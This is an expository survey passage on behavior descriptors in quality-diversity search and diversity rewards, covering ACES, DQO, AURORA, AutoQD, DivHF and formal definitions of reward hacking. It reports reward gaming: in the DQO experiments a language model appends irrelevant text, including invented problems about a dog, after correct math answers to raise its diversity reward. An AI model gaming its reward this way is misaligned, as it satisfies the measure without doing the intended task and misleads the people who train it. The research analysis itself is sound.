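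In more extreme errors, the labeler gave some puzzles in the same version all ten labels, but the researchers inspected these puzzles and found that they did not combine all the skills. They then tested the labeler against their own labels for 60 puzzles. It did well on most skills but missed some, such as stacks and queues. The researchers excluded puzzles with all ten labels when choosing half of the 60, so the test may have made the labeler look more reliable than it was on the full archive.

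Imperfect labels can still help a search. The researchers also measured variety using three embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that similar texts tend to get similar lists. In the first version of the study, ACES produced more varied puzzles than the other methods by two embeddings that it had not used during the search. By the third, a closely related method that also used skill labels did best. A method that used one of the three embeddings as its descriptor did fairly well on that embedding but less well on the other two.

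These results suggest that the skill labels added some real variety, because the gain appeared on measures that the search had not optimized. They don't prove that every filled cell was genuine, because an embedding could also respond to comments or style, and two embeddings could share the same weakness.

In the later version, the best of 11 language models solved 47.3 percent of the ACES puzzles on the first attempt. This is evidence that the simple puzzles from the preliminary experiments did not dominate the final collection, though it does not show whether the skill labels were right.

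A collection that is varied by several measures may still not suit a particular purpose. In the first version, the researchers trained a small language model on each method's puzzles and tested it on existing puzzles. The model did best after training on the least varied collection, whose generator always took its examples from the same starting set. Pourcel and colleagues note that ACES did not aim to improve results on that test. If the goal had been better training data, the number of filled cells would have been a poor measure of success.

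### Irrelevant text after a correct answer

A descriptor can also be gamed in a system that has no archive. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a language model after its initial training, which tends to make its answers more alike. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), a method that adds a reward for variety.

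For each prompt, the language model writes a small group of answers, usually four. A separate model turns each one into an embedding of length 1, which acts as the descriptor. The program then builds a table L of the similarities between the embeddings, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The group's diversity score is

log det(L + I)

where det is the determinant, a number computed from the whole table, and I is a table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The determinant of L alone is the square of the volume that the embeddings span. If two answers have the same embedding, this volume is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, which makes training unstable. Adding I prevents that.

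Each answer earns its ordinary reward plus a share of the diversity score, based on how much the score would fall without it. For a group of two answers with similarity s, this diversity reward is

log((4 − s²) / 2)

Two answers earn about 0.44 each when their similarity is 0.95 and about 0.67 each when it is 0.30. The method also penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting behavior.

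Chen and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They first used an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it correctly worked out that a woman had 110 coins and then started an unrelated multiple-choice question about powers of five.

Correct solutions to an easy problem are often similar, so their embeddings are close together. Adding a different irrelevant ending to each solution moves the embeddings apart and leaves the answer correct, so the diversity reward rises while the outcome reward stays the same. If the designer wanted different ways to solve the problem, the endings don't provide them.

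The researchers then tried to reward variety only in relevant answers by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between each prompt and its answer. The model got around this by adding text that resembled the prompt. In one answer, it correctly calculated how many hours a man named Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, then invented a second problem about walking his dog.

Added text can increase the overall reward even when it lowers the relevance. To take invented numbers, suppose a plain solution has a relevance of 0.9 and a diversity reward of 0.44. Their product, the overall reward, is then about 0.40. If an extra problem about the dog lowers the relevance to 0.7 but raises the diversity reward to 0.67, the product is about 0.47.

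Chen and colleagues report that the irrelevant endings did not appear when they replaced the outcome reward with a reward model, a neural network that scores the whole response. They did not change the diversity measure, so irrelevant text could still have raised measured difference, but it would also have lowered the quality score.

The paper gives examples of the behavior but does not report how often it occurred before or after the relevance test. It also lists the need for a reward model as a limitation, because outcome rewards are simple and common in reasoning tasks. A reward model can also have weaknesses. In Rainbow Teaming, the search misled the model that supplied its fitness scores.

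### Two clusters that look diverse

A search can also take advantage of the way a program combines many differences into one number. A common choice is the average distance between all pairs. Chen and colleagues compared it with the determinant by training models to recommend a city to visit, and then asked each model for 100 recommendations:

| Reward during training | Number of cities | Most frequent recommendations |
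|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | Tokyo (97), New York (3) |
| Quality and average distance | 4 | New Orleans (48), Asheville (37) |
| Quality and determinant | 11 | Budapest (45), Chiang Mai (22), New Orleans (19) |

When the diversity reward used average distance, two cities made up 85 of the 100 recommendations. This was still more variety than without the reward, so the model had not gamed the measure by the definition above. But average distance did not distinguish well between a few distant groups and a wide range of answers.

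Four answers are enough to show the problem. Measure distance as 1 minus similarity, so that opposite embeddings are 2 apart and embeddings at right angles are 1 apart. The next table compares two identical pairs that point in opposite directions with four embeddings at right angles to one another:

| Group of four answers | Average distance | det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs, opposite each other | 1.33 | 5 |
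| Four answers at right angles | 1 | 16 |

Average distance gives a higher score to the group with only two different answers, while the determinant gives a higher score to the group with four. Novelty search is partly protected from this problem because it measures distance only to the k nearest neighbors. A candidate with at least k near-copies gets a novelty score close to zero, however far away the next cluster is.

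The determinant prevents one kind of false variety, but not the kind that comes from irrelevant endings, because their embeddings do differ. Combining differences in a better way does not help if the descriptor measures the wrong differences.

### Different words or different methods

Even relevant answers can differ in ways that do not matter. Two solutions to a mathematics problem might use the same calculation in different words, and someone who wants a second method as a check gains nothing from the second solution. The results of Chen and colleagues on GSM8K show how far apart variety in wording and usefulness can be:

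| Training method | Share of four-word sequences that are unique | Problems with a correct answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 0.32 | 87.9% |
| Extra reward for unlikely answers | 0.86 | 80.4% |
| Extra reward for less predictable words | 0.38 | 92.6% |
| DQO with a reward model | 0.42 | 91.2% |

The method with by far the most varied wording solved the fewest problems in ten tries. Wording would therefore be a misleading measure for a designer who wants variety to raise the chance of at least one correct answer. But that method was not trying to increase the number of unique word sequences, so the result shows that the measure is poor, not necessarily that a search exploited it.

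DQO increased both figures compared with the ordinary reward, and its first answers were about as accurate (76.3 percent versus 76.8). So some of its added variety was probably useful, although a correct answer in ten tries does not show how many different methods the model used.

In a test on general instructions, the researchers gave the diversity reward more influence by reducing the weight of I in the diversity score to a tenth, which increases the penalty for similar answers. The share of unique four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average quality of the first answer fell from 6.56 to 3.44. These figures alone don't show whether the answers lost quality but gained real variety, or gained only variety of no value.

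The researchers also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate diversity. For GSM8K, it gave DQO's answers 0.5 out of 1 and those from ordinary training 0.2. Its explanation mentioned different steps and strategies, but the examples it quoted were phrases such as "Let's denote the total number". These are differences in wording, and answers that open differently may still do the same calculation.

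In a small study of 18 prompts across four tasks, people also rated DQO's answers as more diverse for 17 prompts and equally diverse for one, which supports the claim that readers notice a difference. Participants judged which model was more diverse, but their instructions did not limit diversity to the method of solution, so the study cannot separate method from style. Separating them would require labeling the steps of each solution and counting the different methods.

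### Archives and diversity rewards

The cases differ in where the system uses its measure of difference:

| System | How it encourages variety | What supplies the measure | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classes | An archive with a cell for each class | An image classifier | Patterns that people cannot recognize |
| ACES | An archive with a cell for each combination of skills | A language model that labels puzzles | Claims about skills that the code does not use |
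| DQO | A diversity reward during training | An embedding model | Irrelevant text after a correct answer |

An archive stores the misleading candidates, so a person can inspect them. The search can also reuse them as parents or examples, which is how the false labels in ACES spread. DQO has no archive. It trains the language model itself, so a tendency to add irrelevant text can affect answers to prompts outside the training set.

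DQO also compares only the answers within one small group and keeps no record of earlier groups. A model could in principle use the same few irrelevant endings for every prompt and earn the diversity reward each time. With an archive, the repetition would count against the model if the descriptor treated the endings as the same. The archive would not help if the descriptor failed to record the endings, as happened with some of the goals in NHL 26.

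The details of ACES therefore do not carry over directly to DQO, where random selection of cells cannot explain the irrelevant text. Training likewise cannot explain the false skill labels in ACES. In both systems, though, the program measured difference by reading text that the generator could easily change without doing the task differently. A maze robot's final position is harder to fake because the simulator measures it and, unless the simulator is faulty, the robot has to reach that position.

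## Descriptors learned from data or from human judgments

ACES and DQO both measure difference with neural networks that other people had trained for general purposes. A program can also learn a descriptor for one particular task, so that nobody has to name the features of behavior in advance. A designer's choice of features can hide an exploit, and the learned descriptors that researchers have tried mostly move such blind spots instead of removing them. Someone still chooses the sensors, the training data or the question that people answer, and the training procedure determines which differences are large enough to count.

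### Compressing recordings

AURORA (Autonomous Robots Realising their Abilities) learns its descriptor from raw sensor recordings. In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, Grillotti and Cully (2021) present it as a way to avoid hand-made descriptors, which require prior knowledge and limit variety.

AURORA uses an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses a recording into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the recording from them. Training adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt version more like the original. The few numbers in the middle serve as the descriptor. The algorithm alternates between searching and retraining:

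1. Choose parents from the archive, make randomly changed copies, and run each newcomer.
2. Save the newcomer's fitness and sensor recording, and pass the recording through the encoder to get a descriptor.
3. Add the newcomer to the archive if its descriptor is more than a distance d from its nearest neighbor. A separate rule lets some newcomers replace candidates already there.
4. At iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, retrain the autoencoder on the recordings of all candidates in the archive, then recalculate their descriptors.

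The archive has no grid, because nobody knows beforehand what range the learned numbers will have. Instead, the program keeps the archive close to a target size N by adjusting d after each iteration:

d ← d × (1 + K(n − N))

Here n is the current number of candidates, and K is 0.000005. If the target is 10,000 and the archive holds 12,000, d grows by 1 percent. Every ten iterations, the program empties the archive and adds the candidates back under the new threshold, which removes some of them.

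Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on three simulated tasks and compared it with the same algorithm using a hand-made descriptor:

| Task | What AURORA records | Hand-made descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a maze | A picture of the whole maze at the end | The robot's final position |
| Six-legged robot | A picture from above after three seconds | The robot's final position |
| Robot arm pushing an air-hockey puck | The puck's position at 50 moments | The puck's final position |

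Each picture consists of 12,288 numbers, which AURORA usually compressed to ten. To compare the finished archives, the researchers sorted the candidates into a 40 × 40 grid of final positions. AURORA's coverage was close to that of the hand-made descriptor in all three tasks, although nothing in the program specified that final position was important. In air hockey, the hand-made descriptor led to higher fitness.

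AURORA also found variety that the final position does not record. The researchers sorted the six-legged robots into a second grid by how far their bodies were tilted at the end, and AURORA filled significantly more of this grid whenever its descriptor had more than two numbers. In some runs, it found ways to roll the robot onto its back. In air hockey, pucks that ended in the same area had taken more varied paths. These results are good evidence that a learned descriptor can reveal variation nobody specified, if the recording contains it.

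### What an autoencoder leaves out

An autoencoder can keep only a few numbers, and training uses them where they reduce the error most. The usual error is the average squared difference between m recordings and their rebuilt versions:

error = (1/m) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖², summed over i = 1, 2, …, m

where xᵢ is a recording and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt version. To take an invented case, suppose that every pixel is either 0 or 1 and that the robot covers 100 pixels. If the decoder draws the robot in the wrong place, up to 200 pixels are wrong: 100 where the robot should be and 100 where it should not. Now suppose that an exploit changes a single pixel in one recording out of 1,000. Ignoring the exploit adds only 0.001 to the average error. Training will therefore use the available numbers for the robot's position first, and may never use one for the exploit, even if that pixel shows that the robot has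 broken the rules.

Grillotti and Cully did not test this with exploits, but their results with different descriptor sizes fit the explanation. With a descriptor of only two numbers, AURORA still produced a wide range of robot positions but significantly less variety in body tilt. A robot that rolls onto its back also changes much more of the picture than a single pixel, so the roll is easier for the encoder to represent than a one-pixel change.

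Retraining the encoder could make an omission permanent. If the encoder does not represent an exploit, the exploit gets nearly the same descriptor as an ordinary candidate, and the archive may reject it as not novel. Its recording then never enters the training data, so the next version of the encoder isn't trained to represent it either.

A possible remedy is to breed from candidates whose recordings the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, since these are likely to be unusual. This raised coverage early in the run in both the maze and the six-legged robot task, but coverage later fell in the robot task. The researchers suspect that the archive had filled with outliers that interfered with training. The remedy would also do little to reveal the one-pixel exploit, which barely affects the reconstruction error.

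An encoder cannot recover what the recording leaves out. A picture taken at the end of a trial hides a wall-climbing robot's route just as the final-position descriptor does. The air-hockey recording includes the puck but not the arm, so a proper strike would look the same as a collision bug that sent the puck along the same path. A recording can contain far more than a short hand-made descriptor, but the designer has to decide what to record.

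Some methods train the network on a fixed collection before the search begins. Grillotti and Cully mention one in which robot arms write digits and an autoencoder trained on pictures of handwritten digits provides the descriptor. Nothing in this training requires the autoencoder to distinguish between scribbles that are not digits, so the choice of training data becomes part of the specification.

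### States and actions

A second approach starts with a mathematical description of everything a controller does. In reinforcement learning, a controller is called a policy, and it selects an action in each state of the robot and its surroundings. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which gives the frequency of every combination of state and action:

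ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at time t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The constant γ, which they set to 0.999, makes earlier moments count slightly more than later ones. Under standard assumptions, including that the policy has access to the full state, each policy has its own occupancy measure. There is no conflation at this stage, but the occupancy measure is far too large to use as a descriptor. AutoQD shortens it in five steps:

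1. Run each policy five times and record its states and actions.
2. Turn each pair of state and action into 100 numbers, using cosine functions with random settings.
3. Average these numbers over time, with the same weights as in the formula. The result is the policy's embedding.
4. Find the directions in which the embeddings in the archive vary most, giving more weight to policies with higher fitness.
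5. Keep four of these directions and rescale them so that the middle 90 percent of the archive lies between −1 and 1 on each. A policy's positions along them are its descriptor.

The program repeats the last two steps five times during a run of 500 iterations. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that distances between embeddings approximate a standard distance between occupancy measures, and that the approximation improves with more samples and more cosine functions. The proof applies to the 100 numbers from the third step but not to the four that remain at the end, so policies that differ only in the discarded directions can still share a descriptor.

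Because of the averaging, a single time step contributes at most 1 − γ, or 0.001, of the embedding. A difference in only one sensor also has little effect. For a robot with 17 sensor readings and 6 motor commands, two moments that differ by one standard deviation in a single reading have a similarity of exp(−1/46), or about 0.98, where 1 means identical. An exploit would be easier to distinguish if it lasted a long time or changed many readings at once.

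The fitness weights in the fourth step could give a scoring loophole too much influence over which differences the descriptor measures, because the loophole scores highly. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis warn of a similar problem with useful but mediocre strategies, such as avoiding a fall, where the search might collect many versions of standing safely. However, when they removed the weights in a test with one robot, the results did not change significantly.

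They compared AutoQD with hand-made descriptors and a version of AURORA on six simulated robots. For five of the robots, the hand-made descriptor recorded how often each foot touched the ground. For the swimmer, it described the bending and coordination of the joints and the straightness of the path. The table gives the QD-score in units of 10,000, always measured with the hand-made descriptor and averaged over three runs:

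| Robot | AutoQD | Hand-made descriptor | AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 361.4 | 182.6 | 5.6 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Swimmer (no legs) | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 18.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| BipedalWalker (two legs) | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

AutoQD had the highest average for every robot, even though the measure used the hand-made descriptor. Part of its advantage may come from a larger archive. AutoQD's grid has ten steps along each of four directions, or 10,000 cells, while a foot-contact grid for a two-legged robot has 100 and so stores fewer potential parents. But Ant has four feet, so both grids have 10,000 cells, and AutoQD still scored about twice as high. AURORA's low scores are weak evidence about the picture-based version, because here AURORA compressed only the last state of each run.

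AutoQD's lead was less consistent on a second measure, the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different policies in a collection. Ten identical policies score 1, and ten completely dissimilar ones score 10. AutoQD did best on four robots, but AURORA did best on HalfCheetah and the hand-made descriptor did best on Walker2d. The score uses the same kind of embedding as AutoQD, so it measures differences between policies in the same way.

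A more independent test changed the friction or the robot's mass in BipedalWalker after the search had finished. AutoQD's best policies handled these changes slightly better than AURORA's and far better than those found with the hand-made descriptor. This suggests that some of the added variety was useful.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis watched the HalfCheetah policies and found that many slid forward close to the ground with small, rapid leg movements. These policies counted as diverse by both the Vendi score and foot contact, but they were slow. With Walker2d, AutoQD focused on the lowest joints and missed gaits in which the robot lifted its legs fully. The researchers suggest that the search discovered stable movements early and that the four directions then captured only variants of them. A learned descriptor can therefore miss behaviors because of what the search found early on.

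### Comparisons by people

People can often tell which behaviors are alike without being able to name the features that make them so. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, use this ability in a method called DivHF:

1. Show a person three behaviors and ask which two are most alike and which two are most different.
2. Train a neural network to give similar descriptors to the first pair and dissimilar ones to the second.
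3. Use the network as the descriptor in a search such as MAP-Elites.

Suppose that behaviors 1 and 2 are the most alike, and 1 and 3 the most different. Write s₁₂ and s₁₃ for the similarity of their descriptors. The network's estimated probability of the person's answer is

P = exp(λs₁₂) / (exp(λs₁₂) + exp(λs₁₃))

where λ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects the estimate. Training raises P by adjusting the descriptors. With λ = 5, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a probability of about 0.98, while two equal similarities give 0.5.

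No people took part in the experiments. A program answered the questions by comparing how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The experiments therefore tested whether DivHF could recover a known hand-made descriptor from comparisons, using 25,000 sets of three. Wang and colleagues also trained an autoencoder without any comparisons. The next table shows how often each network identified both pairs correctly, and the QD-score that MAP-Elites reached with it as a percentage of the score with the hand-made descriptor itself:

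| Robot | Both pairs correct, DivHF | Both pairs correct, autoencoder | QD-score, DivHF | QD-score, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 56.3% | 17.1% | 33% | 29% |
| Walker2D | 65.5% | 24.6% | 50% | 30% |
| Ant | 71.9% | 36.5% | 35% | 3% |
| Humanoid | 31.2% | 25.1% | 48% | 40% |

Guessing would be right one time in six, or 16.7 percent, so the autoencoder for HalfCheetah had learned almost nothing about foot contact. It may have captured another kind of variety, but this test did not measure that. DivHF came closer to the intended descriptor in every case, although its QD-score was never much more than half that descriptor's.

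Greater accuracy in identifying the pairs did not always lead to a better archive. On HalfCheetah, a simpler version of DivHF identified both pairs only 34.7 percent of the time, but its QD-score was 54 percent of the hand-made descriptor's, well above the full version's score. QDHF, a similar method that Ding, Zhang and colleagues developed at about the same time, was less accurate than DivHF on all four robots but had a higher QD-score on Walker2D.

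If real people made the judgments, the question they were asked would largely determine what the descriptor captures. "Most alike" doesn't specify in what respect, so someone watching walking robots may pay attention to the gait and miss a loophole that shows only in the score. Different people may also apply different standards, a problem that Wang and colleagues leave for future work. They collected the behaviors for the questions before the search began, so if an exploit appeared later, the network would assign it a descriptor without having been trained on any example of it.

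The number of questions is another obstacle. Answering 25,000 at 30 seconds each would take more than 200 hours, and the researchers found that using too few made the network less accurate. But a person answering that many questions might notice an exploit that the descriptor misses. If one behavior in 1,000 used an exploit and the sets were random, the exploit would appear about 75 times in 25,000 questions. It would affect only about 0.3 percent of the answers, too few to change the descriptor much. An experiment in which a program answers the questions cannot test whether a person would recognize the exploit.

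### Learning from other tasks and earlier recordings

Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2016), in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, learned descriptors from related tasks. According to Grillotti and Cully, they sought a descriptor that improved the success rate across several tasks. Bossens, Mouret and Tarapore (2020), in *Learning Behaviour-Performance Maps with Meta-Evolution*, aimed for more varied behavior across several environments. In both approaches, people specify the descriptor indirectly, by choosing the tasks and the goal. The first approach would not select for a feature that never affected success in the training tasks, even if that feature would reveal an exploit in the next task.

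*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, from September 2026, uses hand-made descriptors, such as a robot's position in a maze or the height of a cube in a robot arm's grip, but learns the neural network that produces the behavior. The method trains this network on recorded behavior, without any reward, and then leaves it unchanged. A list of 50 numbers selects which behavior the network produces, and MAP-Elites varies these numbers instead of the roughly 20,000 connection weights of an ordinary controller. In the two hardest test environments, a maze for a four-legged robot and a manipulation task, the standard searches over connection weights ended with QD-scores near zero, while the new method still found many good solutions.

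The researchers acknowledge that the search also cannot reach behaviors outside the fixed network's range, and they did not measure how far the behaviors they found went beyond the recordings. If the network cannot produce an exploit, no descriptor can reveal it. The choice of recordings therefore matters. Data from random exploration worked better than recordings of experts, and it may also be more likely to include a simulator bug, since experts tend to repeat what already works.

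### Readable cells and moving descriptors

A learned descriptor makes it harder to see why a candidate is unusual. Cully and colleagues could tell that their elbow-walking robot was unusual from its cell, but a cell defined by four learned numbers has no obvious meaning. Doubling the length of the descriptor made DivHF more accurate, but Wang and colleagues warn that too many numbers make a descriptor hard for people to understand and for the search to use.

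One solution is to search with a learned descriptor and then sort the results by features that people can name. For example, Grillotti and Cully sorted their six-legged robots by tilt, which made the upside-down ones easy to find. This works only for features that someone thinks to check, so the designer's assumptions can return during sorting. ACES partly avoids this problem because its language model uses ordinary words as labels, although false comments could make those labels wrong.

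Retraining the encoder also changes which candidates count as new. Suppose the archive requires candidates to be at least 0.3 apart, and an exploit is 0.4 from an ordinary candidate. If retraining reduces that distance to 0.2, the archive may drop one of them, even though neither has changed its behavior. Retraining can instead move the two further apart, but this helps only if the exploit is still in the archive. When Grillotti and Cully retrained the encoder too rarely, coverage for the six-legged robot fell significantly. They explain that the archive then changes more between updates, so each update can alter the descriptors more abruptly.

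Even with frequent updates, a learned descriptor can match behavior poorly. In a maze run where the descriptor had only two learned numbers, some robots that ended close together had very different descriptors, although the pictures showed only the robot's position. A new encoder trained from scratch on the same archive produced descriptors that matched the positions better. Some of the apparent variety therefore came from the order in which the first encoder had learned, and a search that rewards distance between descriptors could have rewarded it as if the behaviors differed.

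The values of a learned descriptor can also mean different things in different runs, so coverage in the learned space is a poor basis for comparison. For this reason, the studies of AURORA, AutoQD and DivHF all measured their results with a hand-made descriptor. These scores mainly measure how well a learned descriptor finds variety that people had already named. The tests of body tilt, puck paths and changed friction provide somewhat broader evidence.

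The main experiments with AURORA, AutoQD, DivHF and behavioral foundation models measured coverage, fitness, similarity and, in one case, performance under changed conditions, but none counted exploits. The closest examples are the upside-down robots and the sliding HalfCheetahs, which the researchers reported as a gain in variety and a loss of quality. It is therefore unknown whether a learned descriptor would reveal more exploits than a hand-made one in the same simulator.

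## Is the descriptor a second specification?

A descriptor, whether learned or made by hand, resembles a fitness function, because both turn something a person wants into something a program can compute. The argument for calling the descriptor a second specification has four premises:

1. The descriptor affects which candidates survive and breed.
2. It stands in for the kinds of difference that someone wants.
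3. A collection can satisfy the descriptor without containing those kinds of difference.
4. Search pressure tends to find such collections.

If all four are true, the descriptor is a specification that a search can satisfy in letter only.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish the ideal objective, which is the outcome an experimenter has in mind, from the explicit incentives, which are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. A specification problem occurs when following the incentives doesn't lead to the ideal objective. In ordinary optimization, they write, the incentive usually translates the objective directly, for example by rewarding accuracy to get an accurate classifier. In open-ended search, which keeps producing new things instead of aiming at one fixed result, the incentive is often a guess about which pressures will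 eventually lead to something good, and they expect this to make the results harder to control. Counting the descriptor among the explicit incentives is an inference from their work, as is the argument in four premises, because they do not discuss behavior descriptors as specifications.

### Addresses and goals

In MAP-Elites, the first premise follows from the rule that a newcomer competes only within its own cell.

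One could object that only the fitness function is a specification. MAP-Elites does not rank one cell above another or reward a robot for having a particular descriptor value. On this view, the descriptor sorts candidates into cells without making any cell a goal.

But the algorithm does reward candidates for reaching empty cells, since it keeps them however low their fitness. The QD-score rewards this too. A candidate with a fitness of 5 adds 5 points if its cell was empty, while one that raises a filled cell from 90 to 94 adds only 4. Novelty search rewards only distance between descriptors. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that in both cases diversity means difference between descriptors, not between the designs themselves.

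The incentive is even more direct in some newer algorithms, and the catalog comparison fails for them. AutoQD, for example, searches with the CMA-MAE algorithm, which ranks new candidates by how much they improve the archive and then shifts its search toward the best-ranked ones. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis describe this as climbing a reformulated version of the QD-score.

A descriptor is not a second specification when it plays no part in the search. If someone evolves robots for speed alone and sorts them by body tilt afterwards, the descriptor can still hide an exploit, but the search could not have gamed it. The same function can therefore be a specification in one project and only a way to display results in another.

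### What someone wants

A second objection is that there is no true diversity for a descriptor to misrepresent. Two robots differ in countless ways, and every measure captures only a few of them. On this view, an archive that is varied according to its descriptor is varied in the only sense anyone has defined. Wang and colleagues call defining a diversity measure a longstanding problem.

A specific purpose can determine which diversity is useful without a universal definition. In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) chose not to use coverage and the QD-score, partly because neither measures the "right" diversity, which depends on the task. They wanted maze robots that could reach the goal by different routes, so they built 16 versions of their maze, each with only one route open, and checked whether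 anything in the archive still reached the goal. For six-legged robots, they removed each leg in turn and measured how fast the robot could still walk using the best stored gait. Either test can show that an archive lacks useful variety even if its cells are full.

The settings of a descriptor often reflect such a purpose. Fuchs and colleagues use a 2-meter limit for similar hockey shots, and they point out that a user who wants strategies to differ more can widen it to 4 meters. The limit therefore depends on how different that user needs two strategies to be.

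A descriptor usually covers only part of what its user cares about. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes a version of MAP-Elites in which language models write short texts, rate their quality and determine where they belong in the archive. One task was to write a story about a spy and a politician. When the stories were arranged by which of the two was the hero, many focused on the hero and neglected how the characters interacted. The researchers remark that a writer would naturally care about that interaction, but nobody had asked for it, so the search did not select for it.

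This reply is weaker in two cases. Someone exploring out of curiosity may not know what variety they want until they see the results, so there is no fixed standard that the search could have missed. In other projects, the descriptor records exactly what the user wants, as the box's final position does for someone who needs a robot arm to put a box in many different places. The arm that wedged the box into its disabled gripper surprised its designers, but it also gave them more of the variety they had asked for.

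### Merging and splitting

The premise that a collection can satisfy a descriptor without the wanted variety has a close parallel in work on reward functions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give what they call the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the reward that a policy π earns from the reward function in use, and J₂(π) the reward it would earn from the true one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

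J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In their example, a robot chooses which rooms of a house to clean, and the attic, bedroom and kitchen are equally important. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is safe in this sense, because changing the choice of rooms to increase that reward never lowers the true reward. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though it leaves more rooms dirty.

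The definition of gaming a descriptor has nearly the same form as Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, with measured and wanted difference in place of the two rewards. But their definition compares single policies, while gaming a descriptor concerns whole collections of candidates. Their main theorem does not carry over either. The theorem is that any two reward functions are hackable across all policies, including those that act at random, unless one is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. The proof relies on a policy's reward being a sum over the states and actions it visits, and coverage is not such a sum because a second candidate in a filled cell adds nothing to it.

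A simpler result applies to archives that keep one candidate per cell. Suppose that the user sorts behaviors into kinds, and that every behavior belongs to one kind. Let D be the number of filled cells, W the number of kinds among the candidates in them, and m the largest number of cells that any single kind can reach. Then

W ≥ D / m

If each kind can reach only one cell, m is 1. Candidates in different cells must then be of different kinds, so W equals D and gaming is impossible. If a kind can reach four cells, an archive with 60 filled cells might contain only 15 kinds. If one kind can reach every cell, a full archive may contain only that kind.

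Descriptors can therefore go wrong in two opposite ways. Conflation merges different kinds into one cell, which loses variety but, in this type of archive, cannot create false variety. False variety appears when the descriptor splits one kind among several cells, as it did with the maze robots that filled 1,024 direction cells from inside a dead end and the simple programming puzzles that entered many ACES cells under false skill labels. One descriptor can do both. Final orientation merges a robot that crossed the maze with one that never left the start, and it splits a robot that turns on the spot among as many cells as there are directions.

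This result also helps answer the objection that a physical measurement, unlike a language model, cannot be manipulated into giving a false answer. The bound depends on how many cells one kind of behavior can reach, not on whether the descriptor values are true. Physical measurement removes false values, but it can still record accurate values that are irrelevant, as it does when the robot turns on the spot and faces every direction.

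The objection is still partly right. A language model can label a puzzle with any skill on the list in a few words, so one kind of puzzle could in principle reach every cell. Physics often restricts a robot much more. Among descriptors equally relevant to the user's purpose, a physical one should be harder to game.

### Does the search find the gap?

Skalse and colleagues ask only whether optimizing the wrong reward could make things worse, and they assume nothing about which policies a search will try. Similarly, a descriptor that one kind of behavior could satisfy many times over may cause no trouble in practice, so the premise about search pressure needs separate evidence.

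There is reason to expect trouble because a search fills the cells that are easiest to reach, and changing an irrelevant feature of a candidate is often easier than finding a new strategy. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In many of them, the system did what the task literally specified without doing what the developers intended. But researchers reported these cases because they were surprising, so the collection does not show how often such behavior occurs.

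Feiden and Garcke (2023) provide more systematic evidence in *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*. They tested whether the QD-score indicates how well a search gets past deceptive rewards. They generated 100 mazes on a 6 × 6 grid and ran each method six times on every maze. An agent scored 1 if it reached the goal; otherwise, its score was based on its straight-line distance from the goal.

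They tested MAP-Elites and a method without a grid, Voronoi-Elites. It keeps an archive of 72 agents, and whenever the archive is too full, the two agents with the closest descriptors compete and the less fit one leaves. Feiden and Garcke added "extinction events", which shrink the archive to 20 agents every 20 generations. The next table gives the share of mazes that each combination solved:

| Descriptor | MAP-Elites | Voronoi-Elites |
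|---|---|---|
| Final position | 86.8% | 94.2% |
| Average state and action | 87.8% | 91.5% |
| Main direction in each fifth of the run | 86.8% | 89.5% |
| Whole path | Not tested | 90.0% |

Among the MAP-Elites versions, the one that used direction as its descriptor had the highest QD-score and the one that used final position had the lowest, yet both solved the same share of mazes. Three versions of Voronoi-Elites had QD-scores between those two and solved more mazes than either. Choosing among these methods by QD-score would therefore have meant passing over three that solved more mazes. Average reward was also a poor guide. In a separate group of methods, a search for novelty alone had an average reward of 0.243, against 0.524 for a search for reward alone, but the novelty search solved slightly more mazes.

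Feiden and Garcke explain that the direction descriptor lets agents gather near the goal. Agents at one good spot can then fill many cells with high scores, which is another case of splitting. With the final-position descriptor, most cells are far from the goal, so agents in them must score poorly. Part of the difference in QD-score therefore comes from the descriptors and would remain even if both searches were perfect.

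For this reason, the study is stronger evidence that the QD-score is a poor measure of exploration than that gaming occurred. It did not count how many kinds of behavior each archive contained. The direction descriptor also did no worse than final position under MAP-Elites, although it did worse in the much harder gauntlet mazes, so a descriptor that splits behavior does not always harm the search.

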